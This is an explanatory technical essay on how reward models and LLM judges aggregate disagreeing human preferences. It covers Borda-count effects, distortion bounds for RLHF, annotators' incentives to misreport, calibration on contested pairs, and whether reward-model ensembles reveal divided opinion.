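Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they prefer answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families. The grant is no use to them, so they prefer answers that use the space for other advice.

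To put numbers on this, let each high-income student lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and each low-income student gain 10. The average effect is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

so the average student is better off with an answer that mentions the grant. If all students vote for what suits them, that answer gets 20% of the votes. The margin that fits those votes is

$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = -1.39$$

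The reward model scores the grant information well below the alternative. The margin would still be −1.39 if the grant were worth 100 units to each low-income student, even though the average effect would then be +19.2. If the company merged votes into majority labels from panels of five, the margin would widen to about −2.79, for the reason given earlier.

Another result in the same paper explains why the size of the benefit isn't counted. A response's Borda count is its percentile in each person's ranking of the responses, averaged across people. A student who finds the grant answer mildly tedious and ranks it last therefore affects its Borda count as much as a student who ranks it first because the grant decides whether they can afford college.

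Whether this is a fault depends on how much strong preferences should count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be quite dangerous, since a small group of fanatics would then outweigh everyone else. Averaging utility also requires someone to decide that 10 units for one student are worth ten times as much as 1 unit for another.

Asking users to rate each answer separately would capture some of the missing strength of preference. A model fitted to these ratings by least squares converges on the average rating, which matches average utility if the ratings report utility accurately. The approach is practical enough that Nvidia's model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench. But an annotator using a five-point scale can't express a benefit of 100. Ratings are also hard to compare between people, as strengths of preference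 are.

The company could also find out which students need the information. If users mention their family's income in the prompt, the context is no longer hidden, and a single reward model can learn to score the grant answer highly only for those who need it.

### Reasons to misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voters can gain by lying under the Borda count, as social choice theorists have long known, and that the same must apply to annotators who want to influence a reward model.

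In the three-response example, the people who value P at 10 honestly prefer Q to R. If slightly more than one in six of them voted for R over Q, Q would win less than 80% of its votes against R. Q's Borda count would then fall below 60%, and P would take the top score. These voters don't need to lie about P, which makes the tactic hard to spot. With only two responses, voters gain nothing by lying, because a vote for the one they like less can only hurt the one they like more.

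This is a theorem about incentives, not a report of what annotators have done. A paid annotator usually sees only a few responses, doesn't know which others are being considered, and may not care what the chatbot eventually says. The risk is more serious when a company learns from its own users' feedback, because the result affects those users.

Researchers have started to design methods that remove annotators' incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a learner called Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately strategyproof, meaning that annotators can gain little by lying. The paper focuses on random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and adopts that person's favourite option. Nobody has a reason to lie under this rule, but it can produce poor results. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under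 Probabilistic Voting*, show that its worst-case result worsens in proportion to the number of options, because one person's favourite may be of little use to everyone else.

### How far short of average utility can training fall?

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, people always vote for the option they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each person's votes follow a separate Bradley-Terry model for that person. Someone who strongly prefers an option votes for it nearly every time, and someone with a weak preference votes almost at random. Vote counts therefore give some information about how strong people's preferences are.

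This changes the financial-aid example. If utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, the low-income students' gain of 10 units becomes 1 and the high-income students' loss of 1 unit becomes 0.1. If people facing the largest possible difference vote against their own preference 1% of the time, low-income students choose the grant answer 99% of the time and high-income students choose it 39% of the time. The grant answer then gets 51% of the votes overall, and its margin is +0.03 instead of −1.39. The failure therefore depends on how reliably people act on mild preferences. High-income students might well act on theirs reliably, because they can easily see that advice about a grant for poorer families doesn't apply to them.

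Gölz and colleagues measure the damage in general using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means training might deliver only half of the achievable average utility. The analysis assumes utilities between 0 and 1, a single prompt, unlimited comparisons, and pairs of independently drawn responses. The parameter $\beta$ represents how consistently people choose. It multiplies the difference between two utilities before the logistic function turns it into a probability. The 1% error rate above corresponds to a $\beta$ of 4.6.

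If each person makes only one comparison, no method of any kind can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6. In other words, no method can promise more than 43% of the achievable average utility.

The proof uses a population similar to the one in the grant example. Suppose 10% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 90% value the special response at 0 and all the others at about 0.048. With $\beta$ at 4.6, the votes on every pair of responses split 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.1, compared with about 0.043 for the others, but the vote counts are identical, so with many responses to choose from, no method can find the special one except by luck. The minority's utility difference is about 21 times as large as the majority's, but because the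 logistic curve flattens out, that difference moves each person's vote only nine times as far from an even split.

RLHF does somewhat worse than this limit. If nothing restricts how far the policy can move, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that this choice's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 in the example. Alipour and Goyal have since lowered that bound to twice the expression, or about 4.7, so the chosen response achieves at least 21% of the achievable average.

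Part of the gap comes from the scores rather than the votes. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to win at least half of the votes against any rival policy. It needs no single score, and it reaches the limit of 2.34 exactly. These bounds describe worst cases, and nobody has shown that real populations resemble them. They also rise with $\beta$, because more consistent voters reveal less about how strongly they feel.

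In practice, developers do restrict the policy with a KL penalty, which penalizes moving far from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. In their example, nearly all of the comparisons involve one popular response that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model mainly fits those comparisons and ranks two other responses in the wrong order. The penalty keeps the policy from moving to the popular response, so training can only shift it between the other two, and shifts it toward the worse one.

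Later work has made this result look less alarming. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those that the starting model generates. It studies a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. Without a mismatch, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. A mismatch causes moderate loss unless it is extreme, and the paper concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree.

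That reassurance applies best to developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses. Developers who reuse an existing reward model, as the Rufus-Air recipe does, can't assume that the responses it was trained on match their own model's. The reassurance also depends on independent sampling. Gölz and colleagues prove that when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion in some cases has no upper limit at any value of $\beta$.

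## Does a reward model's confidence track human agreement?

A reward model's confidence in a pair is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the higher-scoring response. If confidence tracked human agreement, it would be high on pairs where nearly everyone prefers the same response and close to 50% on pairs that split people evenly. The usual calibration metric doesn't measure this. The reward models that researchers have tested directly were no better than chance at identifying pairs that divide people.

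### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration with a single number called expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort pairs into bins by the model's confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with how often the favoured response actually won, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more pairs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{win rate}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\big|$$

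Here $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. An invented reward model tested on 200 pairs might give these results:

| Confidence bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Favoured response won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 80 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 60 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| 90–100% | 60 | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

The ECE is (80 × 5 + 60 × 15 + 60 × 20) / 200, or 12.5 percentage points. This model is overconfident in every bin, but an equally underconfident model would get the same score because ECE measures only the size of the gaps, not their direction.

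### What counts as a win

The winner in a test of expected calibration error (ECE) could be the response that one annotator chose, the one that the majority chose, or the one that experts verified as better.

Single votes are the easiest to obtain, but a reward model's confidence can match them on average without showing which pairs people disagree on. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs in a test set and people split 50–50 on the other half. One model picks the better response on every agreed pair and has 75% confidence on all pairs. Its favoured response wins 100% of votes on the agreed half and 50% on the other, which averages to 75%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But its confidence is 25 points away from the level of agreement on every pair. A model with 100% confidence on the agreed pairs and 50% on the divided ones also has an ECE of zero, so ECE doesn't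 distinguish between the two models.

When calibration is measured against majority labels, a model that always picks the majority's side must be nearly certain to count as calibrated, even where people split 60–40. Its confidence then doesn't reflect how much people disagree. For this reason, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities.

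*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites Baan and colleagues' argument that ECE is ill-defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because there is no correct label to compare with. The paper still reports an ECE based on one randomly drawn label, because a user relying on the model encounters one such label at a time. It also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In the example above, the model with 75% confidence everywhere scores 0.1875, and the model that separates the two halves scores 0.125.

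*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests calibration against a different standard, verified quality. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model gives each response a probability for every whole-number score from 1 to 9. Its developers grouped the scores into "bad", "normal" and "good", and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and human reviewers had verified. Their best 32-billion-parameter version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.18%, compared with 26.72% for the language model they started from. Part of this improvement came from training on quality labels, which concentrated the scores of good responses between 7 and 9 and those of bad responses between 1 and 3.

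Both care-home responses are well written and free of factual errors, so a reviewer could reasonably label both "good". A model that confidently scored each of them between 7 and 9 would pass this test whether people's preferences split 60–40 or 95–5. The developers suggest that a wide spread of scores can reveal disagreement between annotators, but their main experiments compare the model with quality labels and benchmark answers, not with how people split. The 5.18% error is good evidence that the model can identify quality, but it doesn't show whether the model can detect a contested question.

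### Reward models on pairs that divide people

*Diverging Preferences* tests whether a reward model's confidence tracks human agreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and another on every annotator's vote, then tested both on about 500 held-out pairs from that dataset.

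They also tested two large public reward models that were among the best at the time, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Both had already been trained on parts of HelpSteer2, so the researchers tested them only on MultiPref.

The researchers compared reward-model confidence on three kinds of pairs. In "agreed" pairs, no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and in "tied" pairs, most annotators called the responses equal. The third kind is the diverging pairs described earlier, including a stricter group in which each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

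| Reward model | Test data | Confidence, agreed pairs | Confidence, tied pairs | Accuracy on annotators' votes | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| 8B, all votes | MultiPref | 67% | 58% | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| 8B, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| 8B, all votes | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% | 67.8% | 0.489 |
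| Skywork 27B | MultiPref | 84% | 76% | 65.1% | 0.494 |

Zhang and colleagues found that the models favoured one response about as heavily on diverging pairs as on agreed pairs, even when the models had trained on every vote. Nemotron's scores don't convert to probabilities in the same way, but the average gap between its scores for two responses was 7.33 points on agreed pairs and 3.48 on tied ones. Its detection score was 0.400.

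The detection score measures how well a small margin identifies strictly diverging pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen strictly diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen other pair, also known as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. All the single-score models, including two that used a regression loss, scored between 0.400 and 0.494.

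Zhang and colleagues describe this as slightly worse than random. But each test set had only about 55 to 75 strictly diverging pairs, so chance alone could move a score by 0.07 or 0.08. Only Nemotron's 0.400 is clearly below 0.5. It is safer to conclude that small margins carried no useful information about disagreement.

The regression results suggest why. The regression model trained on HelpSteer2's merged ratings had an average score gap of 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.34 on strictly diverging pairs and 0.86 on tied pairs. The gap was slightly smaller when annotators disagreed and much smaller when they were indifferent. The comparison pairs in the detection test probably included ties, which would have had the smallest gaps and hidden the small difference between agreed and diverging pairs. A developer who used small score gaps to find contested questions would mostly find pairs that annotators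 thought were about equal.

This is worse than the Bradley-Terry model requires. The previous section showed that the correct margin is zero for both an indifferent crowd and an evenly polarised one, but the trained models gave smaller margins only when people were indifferent. This is plausibly because margins partly reflect how different two responses are. Two similar answers get similar scores, while a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer differ in many features that affect the score, even if people are divided about which is better.

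The results also show that correcting a reward model's calibration isn't enough for it to detect disagreement. On MultiPref, switching from majority labels to all votes lowered the 8B model's confidence on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%. On average, its confidence now roughly matched its accuracy against individual votes, which was about 65%. But the switch also lowered its confidence on tied pairs, and its detection score stayed below 0.5.

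Skywork's model, by contrast, was overconfident by this standard. Its average confidence was 76% even on tied pairs, while its choice matched individual annotators' votes only 65% of the time. Its ECE against individual votes must have been around 10 points or more, unless tied votes lowered that accuracy or its confidence on diverging pairs was far below the level the researchers describe.

Having only four annotators limits how well any model could do on this test, since some pairs labelled "diverging" would have been labelled "agreed" with a different four. But reward models that output a distribution of scores reached detection scores of up to 0.648 on the same data, so the text does contain some clues about which pairs will divide people.

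*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares models' scores with human ratings on 500 pairs, then repeats the comparison without the pairs on which annotators agreed most. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.246 on the full set and 0.108 on the 325 most disputed pairs. The correlation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.431 to 0.271. Some of this drop may occur because disputed pairs probably have average ratings closer to the middle, which makes them harder to rank. Still, if a reward model stays confident on disputed pairs, it is confident where its scores match human ratings least.

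### LLM judges

Developers who use LLM judges instead of reward models face the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the same test pairs, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot benchmark. The judge could choose a winner or declare a tie.

| Type of pair | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Tied | 42.6% | 51.9% |
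| Diverging, all | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, strict | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked one slightly less often across all diverging pairs, but not on the strictly diverging ones. As with reward models, the judge's verdicts were a better indicator of people's indifference than of their disagreement.

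Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call diverging pairs ties. That is debatable when three of four annotators prefer the same response, because a developer may want the judge to pick the majority's favourite. But on a benchmark that counts wins, a model gets the same credit whether three of four people prefer its response or all four do, and the judge's verdict doesn't show which.

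When annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%, and called the rest ties. When they disagreed about two refusals, the judge preferred responses that suggested professional help and penalised those that plainly stated an inability to comply.

The researchers checked whether this affects WildBench, a real benchmark that uses an LLM judge to score responses to real user requests. They used one of their distributional reward models to rank WildBench's prompts by how divisive the answers from five leading language models were likely to be, and read the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. In six more, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred another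 response in five of those cases.

These numbers are small, and nobody collected human votes on these prompts, so the claim that people would disagree about them rests on the reward model's ranking and the researchers' reading. The results also don't show that the judge was wrong to prefer compliance. But if a developer wants its chatbot to refuse whenever a substantial minority of users would want it to, WildBench will consistently give that chatbot lower scores for refusing.

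### Training on the split

The obvious remedy is to train a reward model to predict the share of people who prefer a response. A loss that rewards this is called a proper scoring rule, which means that the best expected score comes from giving the true probability. The Brier score is one example. If a share $q$ of people prefer response A and the model predicts $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

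The second term depends only on how divided people are, so the model can lower its loss only by moving $p$ closer to $q$. For a 60–40 split, the expected loss is 0.24 for a prediction of 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is a proper scoring rule if the developer applies it to individual votes or soft labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains its standard Bradley-Terry model on soft labels and treats the majority-label version as a separate baseline. But Zhang and colleagues trained models on all votes, which in effect made them soft-label models, and these still failed to detect disagreement. Keeping the votes is necessary for learning how annotators split, but it wasn't enough with about 10,000 pairs and a single score per response.

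Temperature scaling takes less work. It divides every margin by the same number, which a developer chooses to give the best predictions on held-out votes. This can remove much of a model's overconfidence, but it shrinks the margins on agreed and disputed pairs by the same proportion. The pairs stay in the same order when ranked by margin, so the detection score doesn't change.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, instead trained LLM judges to state the probability that response B is better. They compared two ways of using about 50,000 annotations. One judge learned by imitation from 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and the other learned by reinforcement learning from 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The second judge's reward for predicting $p$ was $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise. This is one minus the Brier score, so the judge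 maximizes its expected reward by predicting the share of annotators who would vote for B, even though each prompt has only one vote.

The researchers tested both on 1,000 prompts with ten votes each. These are some of the results, with lower numbers better:

| Method | Squared error, Gemma-2-9B | ECE, Gemma-2-9B | Squared error, Qwen-2.5-7B | ECE, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, reasons and then gives a probability | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
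| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Imitation, ten votes per prompt | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning, one vote per prompt | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward gave the lowest squared error on both language models. On Gemma, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than any of Li and colleagues' methods, although they claim that their methods consistently beat the alternatives on every metric. A squared error of 0.076 means that a typical prediction was about 28 percentage points from the observed share. Allowing for noise in a ten-vote sample, the typical error against the true share must still be at least 23 points. A judge with errors this large would often predict a clear majority where people were evenly split.

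Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, cast the votes in this experiment while playing randomly chosen personas, because few datasets have enough human votes per pair. The judges therefore learned to predict how one language model's answers vary with the persona, and nobody knows how closely that variation resembles disagreement between people. The researchers also tested the judges on about 1,000 comparisons that each had votes from three people. The best Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched the majority on 73% of these, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This test didn't measure how well the judge predicted the size of the majority.

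Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on more prompts than on more votes per prompt. This fits the earlier point that a model can learn from single votes how much people disagree on a type of question. However, the two judges were also trained with different methods, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

Human labels may be hard to replace for predicting disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* finds that larger models and a few examples in the prompt both improve these predictions, but no more than fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand human labels does.

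### Margins scaled to disagreement

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to add information about disagreement to datasets that have only one vote per pair. They asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge each pair ten times, with enough randomness that its answers could vary, and calculated

$$m = \frac{|\,\text{votes for A} - 5\,|}{5}$$

If all ten answers agree, $m$ is 1, while a 6–4 split gives 0.2 and a 5–5 split gives 0. The reward model then trains on the usual loss with $m$ subtracted from the margin:

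$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The loss on a unanimous pair stays high until the chosen response leads by a wider margin, while a pair with an even split gets the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The method therefore mainly widens the score gap on pairs that annotators agree on, and doesn't narrow it on contested ones.

To test it, the researchers took 150 pairs from six datasets and asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each response. They averaged the answers and compared the averages with the reward model's predicted probabilities. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, such as a question about the best season of the year, the correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626, and the average error fell from 26 to 23 percentage points. On prompts with one correct answer, the correlation barely changed. The largest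 gains came on the 50 pairs from datasets the model had not trained on, where the correlation rose from 0.377 to 0.488.

These gains are small relative to the sample, and some may not come from the margin. The researchers downloaded a public reward model as the baseline but trained their own version after trying several learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $m$. The human estimates are also guesses about other people's preferences, although Padmakumar and colleagues cite evidence that such guesses are more reliable than a small direct vote. With an average error of 23 points, a model can still predict a clear win where people are almost evenly split.

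### Ties in RewardBench 2

Standard benchmarks do little to encourage developers to make a reward model's confidence track human agreement. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly measures how often a reward model gives the highest score to the one correct response out of four. Its Ties section uses prompts with several correct answers, so it doesn't test human disagreement either. For example, a prompt might ask for a European capital, in which case "Paris" and "Rome" are equally correct and "Barcelona" is wrong.

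A reward model does well on the Ties section if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the lowest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored incorrect one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. The second requirement makes Ties one of the few benchmark tests in which the size of a margin matters. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are correct answers and "Barcelona" is incorrect. A model that scores them 9, 4 and 3 ranks them correctly but fails the second requirement, because Paris and Rome are 5 points apart while Rome and Barcelona are only 1 point apart.

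But Ties doesn't measure whether confidence tracks human agreement. Everyone can agree both capitals are right, and the benchmark's labels record which answers are correct rather than how many people prefer each one. A reward model could pass Ties and still be 95% confident in its preference between the care-home responses.

Researchers also sometimes leave out this section of the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops its 102 cases, out of 1,865 in total, because they don't fit the paper's evaluation method. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) drops the section too, and counts a judge as wrong whenever the correct response ties with another for the top score. That rule makes sense when one answer is correct, but on contested questions it would penalise a judge for giving equal scores to responses that people are evenly split between.

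### Does only the order matter?

One could object that none of this matters as long as the reward model ranks responses correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model exists to identify good responses, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward is good enough. They propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with ordinary classifiers trained only to get the order right, and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs.

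Better calibration would not change the outcome of best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models. A language model writes, say, 16 responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If response A wins, the user sees it whether the margin is 0.4 or 4. People who prefer response B would still get A, even if the margin accurately reflected how many people preferred each response.

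The argument still assumes that there is a right order to preserve. Sun, Shen and Ton derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that every response has a fixed true utility and that annotators disagree because each has a personal bias. On that view, the people who put the mother's safety first are misjudging a response whose true value is the same for everyone. If they want something different instead, there are at least two correct orders, and the reward model has to combine them. As in the example with responses P, Q and R, a fitted model can then rank Q above P even though 60% of people prefer P.

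The argument also fails when the size of the margin affects training, as it does in RLHF with a KL penalty. Doubling every score there has the same effect as halving the penalty. *RewardBench 2* gives this as a reason for its rule about gaps, because the push towards correct answers should be stronger than the push towards one correct answer over another. A policy trained on a margin of 2.2 for the care-home pair will move further towards response A than one trained on 0.405, although both margins rank the responses in the same order.

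A developer who wants to send contested prompts to more annotators, or treat them differently in training, also needs to know how much people disagree. The ranking of responses A and B doesn't show this, because it is the same whether 51 or 99 people in a hundred prefer A.

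## Can an ensemble of reward models reveal contested values?

A single reward model is often as confident about pairs of responses that divide people as about pairs on which they agree. A developer might therefore train several reward models, called an ensemble, and look for questions on which their scores differ. Ensemble spread is the variation among the scores the models give to one response. It roughly indicates where the models lack data, but it is a poor guide to where people disagree. If 60% of people prefer response A, every model can learn that, and the models' scores will then barely differ.

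### Building an ensemble

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ because training involves chance. A random seed fixes the starting values of the new final layer and the order of the data, so the simplest ensemble repeats the training with several seeds. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) also varied the data. A separate coin toss for each member and comparison decided whether that member counted the comparison twice or ignored it. This is a version of the bootstrap, a statistical method that imitates the different datasets a developer might have collected.

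Training several full copies of a large language model takes a lot of compute, so developers often share most of the network among the ensemble's members. They can freeze the language model and train several small output networks, called heads, on top of it. Or they can train several low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that adjust the layers of a shared model. Dropout requires only one trained model. It switches off a random part of the network each time the model scores a response, so repeated scores for the same response differ slightly.

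### Putting the scores on a common scale

A developer has to give ensemble members' scores the same zero point before comparing them. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so one member might score the two care-home responses 5.2 and 4.8 while another scores them −2.8 and −3.2. The margin is 0.4 in both cases, and the 8-point gap between their scores for response A is meaningless. A rule that took the lowest score would use the score from whichever member had the lowest zero point.

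Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty to the loss for each training pair:

$$\eta\,(r_A + r_B)^2$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two scores towards a sum of zero, so both members in the example would end up near 0.2 and −0.2. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and warns that practitioners often overlook it, which can make the spread look much larger than it is.

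The developer then needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose five members score a response 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1.

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 |
| Median | 1 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.2 |
| Minimum | −1 |

Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the score of any response on which the ensemble members differ. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the choice of aggregation rule made little difference. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall. Every rule returns one number per response, so a developer who wants to know how much the members differed has to record the spread separately.

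### The spread shrinks while the split stays

As the first section showed, more votes make the estimate of a 60–40 split more precise but don't change the split. The spread of an ensemble's margins shrinks in the same way. If a share $p$ of the population prefers A and $n$ people vote, the standard deviation of the fitted margin from one sample of voters to another is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

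With a 60–40 split, this is 1/√24, or about 0.20, for 100 votes and about 0.02 for 10,000 votes. The margins in a bootstrap ensemble would vary by roughly these amounts if each member were fitted to this one pair. The table adds a question on which 95% of people agree.

| Share preferring A | Votes | Best margin | Spread of the margin | Spread of the predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 4.9 points |
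| 60% | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.5 points |
| 95% | 100 | 2.94 | 0.46 | 2.2 points |
| 95% | 10,000 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.2 points |

With 10,000 votes, nearly every member would put the chance that A is preferred between 59% and 61%, even though two people in five still want the other answer. An ensemble that varied only the seed could agree with fewer votes. Its members would all receive the same 100 votes, and each one that fitted them exactly would arrive at a reward gap of 0.405.

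The table also shows that, with the same number of votes, the spread of the margin is larger on the question people agree on (0.46) than on the contested one (0.20). The logistic curve is nearly flat at high margins, so a few votes either way change the fitted margin a lot. A developer who used widely varying margins to find contested questions could therefore pick out settled ones instead.

Measuring the spread in predicted probabilities reverses the order, so the more evenly split question has the larger spread, but only when the questions have similar amounts of data. A question with a 95–5 split and 100 votes still has more than four times the spread of one with a 60–40 split and 10,000 votes. Reward models also generalise from similar pairs, so adding more dilemmas about ageing parents to the training set would reduce the spread on the care-home question even if people still disagreed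 about it.

Whatever an ensemble learns about how people split is in its average prediction. Gleave and Irving use the average to estimate how random the human labels are and the spread of predictions to estimate what the model does not know. But averaging does not obviously fix the problem that single reward models' small margins mostly indicate indifference.

The terms researchers use for the spread in reward-model scores can hide whether models or people disagree. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) scored the same responses with ten independently trained reward models and found a median variance above 3.81 in every dataset. It attributes the variation to "genuine disagreement about preferences" between the models, caused by the randomness of training.

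*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) similarly describes the variation among its ten reward models as "meaningful variance in learned preferences". All ten learned from the same set of about 50,000 pairs, each with a single recorded winner, so their differences can't come from different people's votes. The models shared one language model, and only their ten separate final layers were trained. In principle, the Bradley-Terry loss has one best solution for such a layer, so longer training would probably have brought the ten closer together.

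### Does spread predict a reward model's errors?

Spread could still be useful as a measure of model uncertainty. To test this, Gleave and Irving needed pairs with known choice probabilities, so they trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew artificial votes from those predictions, trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs, and checked whether the spread was larger where an ensemble's predictions were further from those of the first model.

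Spread among the ensemble's members was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which the researchers equate to about 13% of the variance in error. If the true preference probability for a pair is 60%, an ensemble that predicts 60% has made no error. Even a perfect correlation would therefore show that spread identifies wrong predictions, not divided opinion.

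Gleave and Irving also tried using spread for active learning, which means choosing the most informative comparisons to send to annotators. They used a reward model with 417 million parameters and up to 4,096 labels. Choosing the pairs with the largest spread gave no better accuracy than choosing at random, and neither did choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50%. They suspect that human choices on those pairs are close to random, so the model learns little from each label.

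They blamed the weak results on a lack of variety among the members, which all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining directly. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in a random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries faithful to the article. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

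The 25 models performed almost identically on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on assistant dialogues, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. They diverged on newly generated text. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. Some of these differences must be near-ties, which are likely among 16 responses. But models from other pretraining runs also gave a model's top pick markedly lower scores than models from its own run did.

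Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. The researchers used reward models of the largest size to select Reddit summaries, and a still larger reward model compared the selections with summaries from the starting policy. Selections by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Five models that differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. Changing the pretraining seed changes how a model represents language, but every member still learned its preferences from the same annotators' labels.

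### What a comparison of methods found in 2026

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian method that calculates how precisely the data determine the weights of a single final layer. The researchers started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork reward models that already had extensive preference training. They trained these models on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench.

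Each method gives a response a score and an interval around it. The researchers call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If $w$ is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, $CT$ the share it ranks correctly and confidently, and $CF$ the share it ranks wrongly but confidently, its overall score is

$$\frac{CT}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

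A model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with 60% confidently right and 5% confidently wrong, scores 0.71 − 0.14, or about 0.58.

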